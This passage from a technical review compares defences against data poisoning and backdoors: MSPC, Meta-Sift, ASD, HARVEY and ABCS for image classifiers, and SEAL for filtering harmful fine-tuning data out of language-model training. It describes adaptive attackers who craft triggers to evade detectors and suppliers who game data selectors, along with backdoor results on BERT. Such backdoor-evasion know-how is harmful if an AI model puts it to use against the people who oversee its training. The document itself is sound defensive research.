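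False alarms were much rarer on the larger datasets. On Tiny-ImageNet and the ImageNet subset, MSPC flagged at most 0.6% of clean images and caught at least 93.5% of the poison. But the poison it misses can still be enough for an attack to work. On the ImageNet subset, the missed poison amounted to about 0.65% of the original data. When Pal and colleagues removed the flagged images and trained a new network, the Blended attack still succeeded 89.3% of the time.

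With WaNet on CIFAR-10, the attack's success rate after retraining averaged 32.9%, with a standard deviation of 46.6. Two runs at 0% and one at nearly 99% would give these figures, so the method probably worked twice and failed once. Retraining brought the success rate to 0.52% or lower in only four of nine cases, although Pal and colleagues write that it reduces the rate to below 0.52% for most attacks. The false alarms also lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by six to nine percentage points. Pal and colleagues present the retraining as a check on the detection, not as a recommended step.

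They also simulated an attacker who knows the method and has a mask that it learnt. The attacker optimised a new trigger to make predictions unstable under that mask. This lowered the average ℓ of poisoned images from 0.99 to −0.72, slightly below the average for clean images, and the trigger still always worked. But when Pal and colleagues trained a new network on data with this trigger and ran MSPC again, the AUC was 0.95. They suggest that the new run may have learnt a different mask. Meta-Sift resisted disguises fitted to old sifters in much the same way. (The reported standard deviation of 0.33 must be an error, since three AUCs with an average of 0.95 can't vary that much without exceeding 1.)

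### Safe data for fine-tuning a language model

Companies often fine-tune a language model that already refuses harmful requests, training it further on data for a particular task. Some of that data may contain harmful answers, and training on them can undo the earlier safety training. SEAL tries to find and remove such examples before fine-tuning. Unlike Meta-Sift, it requires a trusted dataset *T* of safe questions and answers.

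Each example *i* in the fine-tuning dataset *D* has its own parameter $\omega_i$, and a softmax turns these parameters into weights:

$$p_i(\omega) = \frac{e^{\omega_i}}{\sum_{k} e^{\omega_k}}$$

The loss $L_i(\theta)$ is the cross-entropy averaged over the words or word pieces of the answer. Shen and colleagues then solve:

$$\min_{\omega} \; \frac{1}{|T|} \sum_{j \in T} L_j(\theta_\omega)$$

$$\text{subject to} \quad \theta_\omega = \arg\min_{\theta} \; \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{i \in D} p_i(\omega)\, L_i(\theta)$$

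The inner problem is to fine-tune the model on the weighted data. The outer problem is to choose weights so that the fine-tuned model still has a low loss on the safe data. Meta-Weight-Net has the same arrangement, except that it uses a weight network instead of a separate weight for each example. The table compares this method with the two image methods.

| Method | Outer objective | Data it covers | Inner problem | What the defender must trust |
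|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-Sift | maximise the classifier's loss | examples left out of training | train the classifier on the other examples | that most of each class is clean |
| MSPC | minimise the stability of predictions under scaling | images marked as clean | fit a mask to the images marked as poisoned | that poisoned images carry a trigger that survives scaling |
| SEAL | minimise the language model's loss | separate safety data | fine-tune the model on weighted data | the safety data |

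### How SEAL trains its selector

To avoid retraining the model for every set of weights, Shen and colleagues turn the inner problem into a penalty and optimise the model and the weights together:

$$\min_{\omega, \theta} \; \frac{1-\gamma}{|T|} \sum_{j \in T} L_j(\theta) + \frac{\gamma}{|D|} \left[ \sum_{i \in D} p_i L_i(\theta) - \min_{\theta'} \sum_{i \in D} p_i L_i(\theta') \right]$$

The bracket is zero when θ fits the weighted fine-tuning data as well as any model could. A larger γ enforces this more strictly. To estimate the minimum, the program trains an auxiliary model $\hat\theta$ on the weighted fine-tuning data alone, while θ trains on the safe data too. For each sampled example, it then updates the selector:

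$$\omega \leftarrow \omega - \alpha \left( L_i(\theta) - L_i(\hat\theta) \right) \nabla p_i(\omega)$$

Suppose an answer that explains how to break into a database has a loss of 2.5 on θ and 0.5 on $\hat\theta$. The gap of 2.0 suggests that the answer conflicts with the safe data, so its weight falls. A difficult but harmless proof might have a loss of 2.5 on both models. It has no gap, so its weight stays the same.

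The experiments use a version that takes less compute because it omits the auxiliary model. Shen and colleagues assume that a large model could fit all the fine-tuning data almost perfectly, which makes $L_i(\hat\theta)$ about zero. The update then depends on $L_i(\theta)$ alone, and the proof loses as much weight as the break-in instructions. The assumption is about the loss a model could reach with enough training, and the loss of actual models may stay far above that. *Bilevel Data Curation for LLM Fine-tuning* (Xiao, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) reports a loss of 1.27 on the same fine-tuning data for a Llama model with eight billion parameters trained on the full dataset.

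The version that takes less compute is also closer to a cross-split test than it looks from the formulas. In the main Llama experiment, γ starts at 0 and rises by 0.03 per epoch over three epochs, so the safe data always has more than 90% of the weight in the model's update. SEAL in effect trains mostly on trusted data and lowers the rank of examples with a high loss. The trusted data acts as a training split that the defender already knows to be clean.

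### What the experiments show

For the main tests, Shen and colleagues mixed 90,000 examples from SlimOrca, a general instruction dataset, with 22,000 potentially unsafe ones from Anthropic's red-teaming data, in which people try to provoke harmful answers. They call the mixture RedOrca. They fine-tuned models on the 80% of examples that SEAL weighted highest. GPT-4 then compared each model's answers with those of a model trained on all the data. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that each method won, so 50% means no improvement. HH contains dialogues that test helpfulness and harmlessness, and HEx-PHI contains harmful requests.

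| Method | Llama-3-8B: HH | SlimOrca | HEx-PHI | Merlinite-7B: HH | SlimOrca | HEx-PHI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random 80% | 50.8 | 50.8 | 56.3 | 60.0 | 55.0 | 50.0 |
| DSIR | 57.6 | 55.8 | 54.0 | 62.3 | 53.0 | 56.4 |
| SafeInstr | 58.0 | 54.2 | 64.5 | 64.4 | 53.6 | 62.9 |
| SEAL | 60.2 | 53.9 | 69.3 | 76.7 | 55.8 | 61.5 |
| SEAL with SafeInstr | 67.2 | 53.9 | 77.3 | 76.4 | 53.8 | 64.9 |

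DSIR selects examples whose word statistics resemble those of the safe data, and SafeInstr adds a few safety examples to the fine-tuning data. SEAL did best on average among the methods used alone, and combining it with SafeInstr helped most on harmful requests. On the smaller Pythia-2.8B, SEAL had a 62.2% win rate on HH but did slightly worse than random selection on HEx-PHI.

These figures measure preference, not how often a model gives harmful answers. Some also vary for reasons unrelated to safety. A random 80% of RedOrca contains about the same share of unsafe examples as the whole, yet Merlinite trained on it won 60% of the HH comparisons.

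The design also makes selection easier than usual. The "safe" dataset consisted of 112,000 other examples from SlimOrca, the same source as the harmless part of RedOrca. The selector could therefore succeed by recognising SlimOrca's style, without learning anything general about safety. Keeping 80% of the data also matches the harmless share almost exactly, so the threshold objection to Meta-Sift applies here too. However, Shen and colleagues found that SEAL preserved safety reasonably well when it kept between 20% and 80% of the data.

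When only 20% of the data was kept, random selection improved safety about as much as SEAL did. On Merlinite, a random fifth of the data raised the average win rate on the two safety tests by 15.2 percentage points, compared with 14.2 to 14.5 for SEAL's fifth. The random fifth still contains unsafe examples, but far fewer than the full dataset. At 80%, SEAL gained 15.7 to 19.1 points and random selection only 5.0. Training the selector took 14 to 20 hours on one graphics card, while fine-tuning on all the data took 16. The defender can reuse the selection for other models, and the selectors in this comparison were trained with smaller models than Merlinite.

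When the fine-tuning data was already harmless, SEAL made little difference. On Llama-2-7B, its average win rate was 51.5%, compared with 50.8% for random selection.

### Later tests and changes

Xiao and colleagues, who include one of SEAL's designers, analyse which examples the ideal solution would select. They assume one model could fit every fine-tuning example with zero loss. An example is useful if some model with the lowest possible loss on the trusted data also fits it perfectly. They prove the best weighting gives all its weight to useful examples, whereas mixing the trusted and fine-tuning data always includes the useless ones.

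The theorem supports a pure selection, but it doesn't show that the order of the weights is meaningful, and SEAL uses that order to decide what to keep. A model that can reach zero loss fits every example with nonzero weight perfectly, however small the weight is. Putting all the weight on a single useful example is therefore as good a solution as spreading it over thousands.

Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection*, found a practical problem with the order. On RedOrca, SEAL gave 42% of the total weight to 5% of the examples. They argue that the many weights close to zero are then hard to rank reliably, and add a term to the outer objective that favours an even spread:

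$$\lambda \sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

This sum is lowest when all weights are equal. With λ = 1, the top 5% of examples received only 13% of the weight.

They then tested both versions on 25,000 medical questions and answers, of which 5,000 were originals with a high risk score. Each method kept 80% of the data. The table shows how often a language model judged the fine-tuned model's answers to patients to be safe.

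| Selection | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| All 25,000 examples | 57.3% | 79.8% |
| Random 80% | 62.9% | 81.8% |
| SEAL | 64.7% | 82.6% |
| SEAL with even-spread term | 69.3% | 85.6% |

SEAL outperformed random selection by only 1.8 and 0.9 percentage points, much less than its original results suggest. The added term helped more than SEAL did. But Shi and colleagues used a single random seed, and training on a random selection alone outperformed training on the full dataset by up to 5.6 points, so small differences in this table may be due to chance.

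A concentrated weighting can also be useful. *Safety at One Shot* (2026) encourages it and uses bilevel selection to find a single safety example for repairing a model after fine-tuning.

Other methods don't use SEAL's fixed ranking of whole examples. *Antibody* (2026) points out that a fine-tuning service would have to train a new selector for every customer's dataset, and instead adjusts each example's influence during fine-tuning. *Token-level Data Selection for Safe LLM Fine-tuning* scores individual tokens (words or word pieces), which could preserve the harmless parts of an answer. Xiao and colleagues keep the questions and let the model write new answers to some of them, because a harmful question can still be useful when paired with a safe answer.

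None of these changes removes the need to trust the safety data. According to the survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), SEAL's effectiveness depends on how well that data covers the possible harms. An attacker could also write examples that the selector is likely to choose. *Characterizing and Defending Utility-Hijacking in Instruction-Tuning Data Selection* (2026) warns that a data supplier can exploit a selector by adapting to it, and that a selector better at finding useful data isn't necessarily safer. For the version of SEAL that uses less compute, such an example would need a low loss on a model trained mostly on safe data, much as a Narcissus image may have a low loss on a clean classifier.

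## Re-splitting the data as the model trains

Meta-Sift produces a base set of typical images, which is too small and too easy for training a good classifier. Three later defences for image data aim to produce the classifier itself. They split the poisoned dataset many times while a network trains, so a later split can correct an earlier one. ASD, from *Backdoor Defense via Adaptively Splitting Poisoned Dataset* (2023), uses a network trained mostly on clean labels to look for poison. HARVEY instead trains a strongly backdoored network to find it. ABCS keeps the images whose predictions stay uncertain for longest.

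### Two pools

ASD divides the dataset into a clean pool $D_C$, which keeps its labels, and a polluted pool $D_P$, which loses them. The network trains on both by minimising

$$\sum_{(x,y) \in D_C} L_s(x, y; \theta) + \lambda \sum_{x \in D_P} L_u(x; \theta)$$

The left-hand term is an ordinary loss on labelled images. The right-hand term needs no labels, because the program uses the network's own guesses as targets. The network can still learn what signs look like from a stickered stop sign in the polluted pool, but not that a sticker means "speed limit", because ASD has removed that label.

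Gao, Bai and colleagues, in *Appendix*, the supplement to the ASD paper, set out the procedure. On CIFAR-10, training lasts 120 epochs, and the program forms the pools again in every epoch:

1. For the first 60 epochs, the clean pool contains 10 images per class that the defender knows to be clean. Every five epochs, it grows by another 10 images per class, chosen for their low loss. It ends up with about 1,200 images, or 2.4% of the data.
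2. For the next 30 epochs, the clean pool is the half of the dataset with the lowest loss, regardless of class.
3. For the last 30 epochs, it is the half whose loss falls least in a trial update.

The pool has to grow slowly at first. When Gao and colleagues let it grow by up to 1,000 images per class at a time, it took in many poisoned images, especially with WaNet and the label-consistent attack. Accuracy also collapsed without the early quotas per class. But when they kept the quotas after epoch 60, more poison from the attacked class entered the pool, and BadNets succeeded at a poison ratio of 20%.

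Up to epoch 90, ASD relies on much the same signal as Meta-Sift. The network has trained on few false labels, so the poisoned images have a high loss. Hard clean images also have a high loss and stay in the polluted pool, which lowers accuracy. In a test without the last stage, accuracy was about 80%, compared with about 93% for the full method.

### The trial update

To find the hard clean images, ASD copies the network and trains the copy for one epoch on the whole poisoned dataset with its given labels. It then compares each image's loss before and after that epoch, and discards the copy.

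The table shows four invented traffic signs that follow the pattern in Gao and colleagues' loss curves.

| Image | Label | Loss before | Loss after | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear stop sign | stop | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Slightly blurred stop sign | stop | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Faded stop sign | stop | 3.20 | 2.80 | 0.40 |
| Stickered stop sign | speed limit | 3.00 | 0.10 | 2.90 |

Suppose the defender wants to keep three of the four images. If the defender ranks them by loss before the update, the stickered sign comes ahead of the faded one, so the defender keeps the poisoned image and drops a clean one. No threshold on that loss keeps the faded sign and rejects the stickered one. If the defender instead ranks the images by how much their loss falls, the stickered sign comes last by a wide margin, so the defender drops it.

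The stickered sign's loss falls quickly because many other images have the same sticker and the same false label. For a single small training step on *n* examples with learning rate β, the fall in the loss of example *i* is approximately

$$L_i(\theta) - L_i(\theta') \approx \frac{\beta}{n} \sum_j \nabla L_i(\theta)^\top \nabla L_j(\theta)$$

These are nearly the same gradient products as in Meta-Sift's hypergradient. For a stickered sign, hundreds of other stickered signs add large positive terms to the sum. A faded sign may be difficult for reasons few other images share, so its sum is small.

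The formula also suggests that the trial update should fail on some bad images. If a cat is labelled "dog" at random, with no trigger, few other images share its error, so its loss would fall slowly and ASD would probably mistake it for a hard clean image. ASD could also miss Narcissus images if their loss is already low before the update, because it would have little room to fall and they would look like easy clean images. Gao and colleagues did not test Narcissus or attacks that change only labels.

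The trial update also needs careful tuning. According to Gao and colleagues, training the copy for several epochs instead of one lets it learn hard clean images as well, so the faded sign's loss would fall almost as far as the stickered sign's. If the learning rate is too low, the loss on ordinary images barely falls, and they fill the clean pool in place of the hard ones. Updating every layer at a poison ratio of 1% narrowed the gap between hard clean images and poisoned ones so much that the model learned the backdoor. The default in the paper's main text is to update the last three layers with Adam, but in the appendix it is to update the final layer and half of the feature layers with stochastic gradient descent. The published code is therefore the better guide for reimplementing ASD.

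### How clean the seeds must be

The method starts with 100 clean images, or seeds, on CIFAR-10, far fewer than the 1,000 that I-BAU received in Meta-Sift's tests. Gao and colleagues found that the defense weakens with fewer seeds. With 50, the Blended attack's success rate rose from 1.6% to 10.4%. With 10, it reached 99.1%, and WaNet's reached 99.7%.

With one to three poisoned seeds among the 100, the success rates of four attacks stayed below 5%. With four poisoned seeds, the Blended attack succeeded 99.9% of the time and the label-consistent attack 98.9%, but BadNets and WaNet still failed.

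This tolerance is not enough for seeds drawn at random from the poisoned data. In most of these tests, the poisoned images made up 5% of the dataset and all had the target label, so they were about a third of the target class. Ten random seeds from that class would include four or more poisoned images over 40% of the time. A defender without trusted images could use Meta-Sift to find the seeds, and it would need to find only 10 images per class.

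Gao and colleagues suggest taking the seeds from another dataset. They trained a network on 100 labelled ImageNet images together with the unlabelled CIFAR-10 images, then briefly fitted its final layer to the poisoned labels. The resulting network had about 52% accuracy. Starting from this network, ASD reached over 92% accuracy with attack success rates of at most 3.5% in four tests.

### ASD's results and cost

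The table shows averages over six attacks: BadNets, Blended, WaNet, IAB, the label-consistent attack and Refool, which uses reflections as triggers. The results for ImageNet and VGGFace2, a dataset of face photographs, are on subsets of 30 classes.

| Dataset | Clean accuracy, no defence | Clean accuracy, ASD | ASR, no defence | ASR, ASD | Time for ASD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.2% | 93.3% | 99.4% | 1.1% | 2.8 hours |
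| GTSRB | 97.4% | 97.0% | 99.9% | 0.1% | 2.3 hours |
| ImageNet subset | 80.0% | 82.7% | 90.1% | 0.3% | 7.5 hours |
| VGGFace2 subset | 91.4% | 91.4% | 99.3% | 0.5% | not reported |

ASD's gain in accuracy on ImageNet over the undefended network probably has little to do with removing poison, because ASD trained for 120 epochs with the semi-supervised method, while the undefended network trained for 90 epochs without it.

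Gao and colleagues also simulated an attacker who knows about the trial update and wants the network to learn the poison slowly. The attacker optimised a trigger to give poisoned images small gradients on a clean network. The attack succeeded 99.8% of the time without a defence and 1.4% with ASD. The trigger was fitted to one network and worked less well on others, much like the disguises fitted to old sifters in Meta-Sift's tests. A trigger that every network learns slowly would be a harder test.

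### Training a backdoored model on purpose

Zhao and Wressnegger (2025), in *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, argue that it is easier to train a network to recognise poison than to recognise clean data. Their method, HARVEY, needs no clean seeds. It has four stages:

1. An ordinary network trains on the whole dataset for 20 epochs. The half of the images with the lowest loss becomes the suspect set.
2. A new network, the reference model, goes through 20 rounds. In each, it trains on the suspect set for 10 epochs and then spends one epoch unlearning the images currently marked as clean. HARVEY measures its loss on the whole dataset and marks low-loss images as poisoned. The half of these with the lowest loss becomes the next suspect set.
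3. The reference model from round 1 checks the images that the final reference model marks as poisoned, and HARVEY returns those with a high loss to the clean set.
4. A fresh network trains on the clean set in the ordinary way for 100 epochs.

Repeated rounds raise the share of poisoned images in the suspect set. Suppose 5,000 of 50,000 images are poisoned and all of them fall into the first suspect set. They then make up 20% of that set, compared with 10% of the full dataset. Suppose the next split marks 15,000 images as poisoned, again including all 5,000. If the 5,000 have the lowest losses, they make up two thirds of the 7,500 images in the new suspect set. The reference model therefore trains on a growing share of poisoned images, while the unlearning removes what it has learnt about clean ones.

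By the last round, the reference model gives a low loss to nearly everything in the target class, even genuine speed-limit signs. The round 1 model still distinguishes these from stickered stop signs, so HARVEY uses it to recover the genuine signs.

To split the data, HARVEY uses the reverse cross-entropy, which for a label *y* simplifies to

$$L_{\text{RCE}} = C\,(1 - p(y \mid x))$$

The constant *C* is the largest possible value, and the threshold is *C*/2. An image therefore counts as poisoned if the reference model gives its label a probability above one half. (The stated settings don't quite match. A threshold of 4.6052 is half of *C* for a different constant from the one in the paper, and would move the cut-off to a probability of 0.6.)

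Zhao and Wressnegger credit much of HARVEY's success to this loss. When they used ordinary cross-entropy instead, accuracy fell by 3.5 to 9.5 percentage points in four tests. But both losses depend only on the probability of the label, so they rank images identically. The difference comes from the threshold, which Zhao and Wressnegger set to 5.0 for cross-entropy. This marks an image as poisoned if the model gives its label a probability above 0.7%, and so discards far more clean data. With a threshold of ln 2, or about 0.69, cross-entropy would give the same split. The advantage of the reverse loss is that its fixed range makes a sensible threshold obvious.

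### HARVEY's results and cost

Zhao and Wressnegger tested six attacks, usually with 10% of the dataset poisoned. They used a ResNet-34 for Tiny-ImageNet and a ResNet-18 for the other datasets. The table gives averages over these attacks and the reported running time for each dataset.

| Dataset | Clean accuracy, no defence | Clean accuracy, HARVEY | ASR, HARVEY | Ordinary training | HARVEY |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
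| CIFAR-10 | 93.7% | 93.6% | 0.85% | 0.52 hours | 0.95 hours |
| GTSRB | 97.3% | 96.6% | 0.00% | 0.42 hours | 0.74 hours |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 57.0% | 57.1% | 0.11% | 3.19 hours | 5.68 hours |

HARVEY takes about 1.8 times as long as ordinary training. Two older defences, ABL and CBD, finish sooner in the paper's timings, although its text describes HARVEY as slightly faster.

The clean set is large and nearly pure. With BadNets on CIFAR-10, HARVEY caught all 5,000 poisoned images and wrongly discarded almost 4,000 clean ones, about 9% of the clean data. With WaNet, it missed about 73 of the 5,000 poisoned images. These made up 0.17% of the clean set, too few for the backdoor to work, and the attack success rate was 1.22%. A random base set of 1,000 images from this clean set would still contain one or two poisoned ones, too many for the most fragile defences.

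HARVEY also withstood an attacker who copied one clean image many times to create a cluster as easy to learn as the poison. Attack success rates stayed at or below 2.57%, but accuracy fell to 88–92%, partly because the copies replaced other training images.

### Why poison has a low loss in one method and a high loss in another

Meta-Sift treats a high loss as a sign of poison, while HARVEY treats a low loss as one. Both can be right because the loss depends on what the network has trained on. A network that hasn't trained on stickered stop signs has a high loss on them because their labels are false. After enough training on them, its loss on them is lower than on many clean images, because a sticker is simpler than the varied shapes and colours of real signs.

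| Network | Labels in its training | Easy clean images | Hard clean images | Poisoned images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASD before the trial update | mostly clean | low loss | high loss | high loss |
| ASD after the trial update | all labels, for one epoch | low loss | high loss | low loss |
| HARVEY's final reference model | mostly poisoned | high loss outside the target class | high loss outside the target class | low loss |

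ASD measures each image's loss before and after a trial update. An image whose loss falls from high to low is likely to be poisoned, which neither measurement could show alone.

Meta-Sift is harder to categorize because its classifiers train on the poison, though only briefly and from random parameters. ASD's copied network learns the poison in one pass, but starts with features from 90 epochs of training. HARVEY waits 20 epochs before its first split. Meta-Sift may therefore work only during a short period early in training, which would also explain its poor results on top of a pretrained encoder, where the features are good from the start.

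The older defence DBD can fail when the model is not in the state the method relies on. DBD learns features without any labels, fits a final layer to all the labels for 10 epochs, and keeps the half of the data with the lower loss. The features are supposed to group a stickered stop sign with other stop signs, so that its false label has a high loss. In Zhao and Wressnegger's tests on Tiny-ImageNet, DBD kept at least 95% of the poison. This nearly doubled the share of poison in the data it kept, and every attack succeeded 100% of the time.

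A defender therefore can't interpret a loss without knowing the network's training history. HARVEY controls that history by reinforcing whatever the network learns most easily, but this fails if the network doesn't learn the poison early. HARVEY's first suspect set then contains little poison, and later rounds may reinforce something else.

### Adding up uncertainty over training

*Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection via Cumulative Entropy* (Zhao and Wressnegger, 2026) presents ABCS, a method that looks for a coreset without poison. A coreset is a subset on which a model trains almost as well as on the full dataset. ABCS doesn't try to recover all the clean data, and its goal falls between Meta-Sift's small base set and HARVEY's nearly complete one.

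It scores each image by the entropy of the network's prediction. If $p_t(c \mid x)$ is the probability of class *c* after epoch *t*, then

$$H_t(x) = -\sum_{c} p_t(c \mid x) \log p_t(c \mid x)$$

Entropy is near zero when one class has almost all the probability, and highest when all classes are equally likely. Unlike a loss, it doesn't depend on the label. In every epoch, ABCS rescales the entropies so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1. The cumulative entropy is the average of the rescaled values $\tilde H_t$ over *T* epochs:

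$$\text{CENT}(x) = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \tilde H_t(x)$$

Suppose a stickered stop sign has rescaled entropies of 0.50, 0.02 and 0.01 at three points in training, and an ordinary stop sign has 0.70, 0.30 and 0.02. Their final values are so close that chance could reverse their order. Their averages, 0.18 and 0.34, are further apart because they also reflect how early the entropy fell. A faded sign with 0.90, 0.80 and 0.50 averages 0.73. ABCS keeps the images with the highest scores, so it ranks the faded sign first.

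This preference is the opposite of Meta-Sift's, and it helps a coreset replace the full dataset in a way that a set of typical images can't.

### How much ABCS selects

ABCS uses a 10-epoch warm-up to decide how many images to keep. It computes the average rescaled entropy of the correctly classified images and counts how many images in the whole dataset score above that average. With the Blended attack, this came to 54% of CIFAR-10, 33% of GTSRB and 82% of Tiny-ImageNet.

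Leaving misclassified images out of the average matters most on difficult data. Misclassified images tend to have high entropy, so including them raises the threshold and shrinks the selection. On Tiny-ImageNet, including them reduced the selection to 49% and accuracy from 61.1% to 38.5%.

After the warm-up, ABCS runs 40 selection epochs. In each one, it trains the network on all the data, makes it partly unlearn the images with above-average entropy, and adds the new entropies to the running score. To unlearn an image, ABCS trains the network towards a flatter target. For ten classes, the default target gives the labelled class a probability of 0.19 and each of the others 0.09. Unlearning keeps predictions on hard clean images uncertain, while predictions on poisoned images stay confident. Without the warm-up and the unlearning, more WaNet images entered the coreset.

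The selected images contain very little or no poison. On CIFAR-10 with 5% poison, the coreset's share of poison rounded to 0.00% against four of eight attacks. It was 0.20% with WaNet and 0.54% with Adaptive Blend. The Adaptive Blend figure is an NCR of 11%, or about 150 poisoned images among 28,000. The coreset is much larger than Meta-Sift's safe selection of about 5% of a dataset, but less pure. A base set of 1,000 images drawn at random from the Adaptive Blend coreset would contain about five poisoned ones.

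### The three defences on the same attacks

Zhao and Wressnegger also tested ASD and HARVEY on CIFAR-10, with five runs per attack. The ISSBA attack hides a different faint trigger in each image, and the Low Frequency attack uses a trigger without fine detail. The table gives average attack success rates.

| Attack | ASD | HARVEY | ABCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 1.4% | 1.1% | 1.0% |
| Blended | 5.5% | 0.9% | 0.8% |
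| Label-consistent | 1.3% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| IAB | 2.3% | 2.0% | 1.2% |
| WaNet | 17.3% | 1.8% | 0.9% |
| ISSBA | 2.3% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Low Frequency | 5.7% | 39.6% | 3.0% |
| Adaptive Blend | 34.8% | 75.4% | 5.7% |
| *Average clean accuracy* | 93.2% | 93.7% | 94.4% |

Without a defence, average accuracy was also 94.4%, so training on little more than half of the images did not measurably reduce ABCS's accuracy. The whole procedure took 0.97 times as long as ordinary training on CIFAR-10 and 0.75 times as long on GTSRB, because the final network trains on fewer images. On Tiny-ImageNet, where ABCS keeps most of the data, it took 1.25 times as long.

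HARVEY's failures are credible because its own designers report them. Its results with Low Frequency had a standard deviation of 51 percentage points across five runs, so it probably failed completely in two of them. On GTSRB, Low Frequency succeeded against it 99.8% of the time and Adaptive Blend 96.7%. ASD's results are a little less certain, because its designers measured a success rate of only 1.7% for WaNet. The retest had a standard deviation of 21 points, so one or two bad runs may explain most of the difference.

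Adaptive Blend probably defeats HARVEY because its partial triggers take longer to learn. ASD, which uses clean seeds, did better against this attack and against Low Frequency, perhaps because its clean-trained network works even when the poison isn't easy to learn. ABCS did best of all, even though it also relies on early learning. It may benefit from discarding nearly half of the data, which lets it reject doubtful images that HARVEY has to classify.

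ABCS was weakest on text. Zhao and Wressnegger used it to fine-tune BERT, a pretrained language model, to classify film reviews as positive or negative. An attack that inserts a rare word succeeded 4.9% of the time, but one triggered by a particular sentence structure succeeded 12.7% of the time. ABCS also has more difficulty when less of the data is poisoned. When only 1% of CIFAR-10 was poisoned, the network learnt the backdoor more slowly and some poison entered the coreset, although attack success rates stayed below 5%.

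Zhao and Wressnegger's tests of HARVEY and ABCS, like the tests of ASD, did not include labels flipped without a trigger. A cat labelled "dog" would probably have a high loss on HARVEY's backdoored network and an uncertain prediction in ABCS, so both methods would tend to keep it. Meta-Sift, by contrast, kept such images out of its base sets as long as most labels were correct. Someone who expects false labels as well as backdoors would need another filter before training on the data that HARVEY or ABCS selects.
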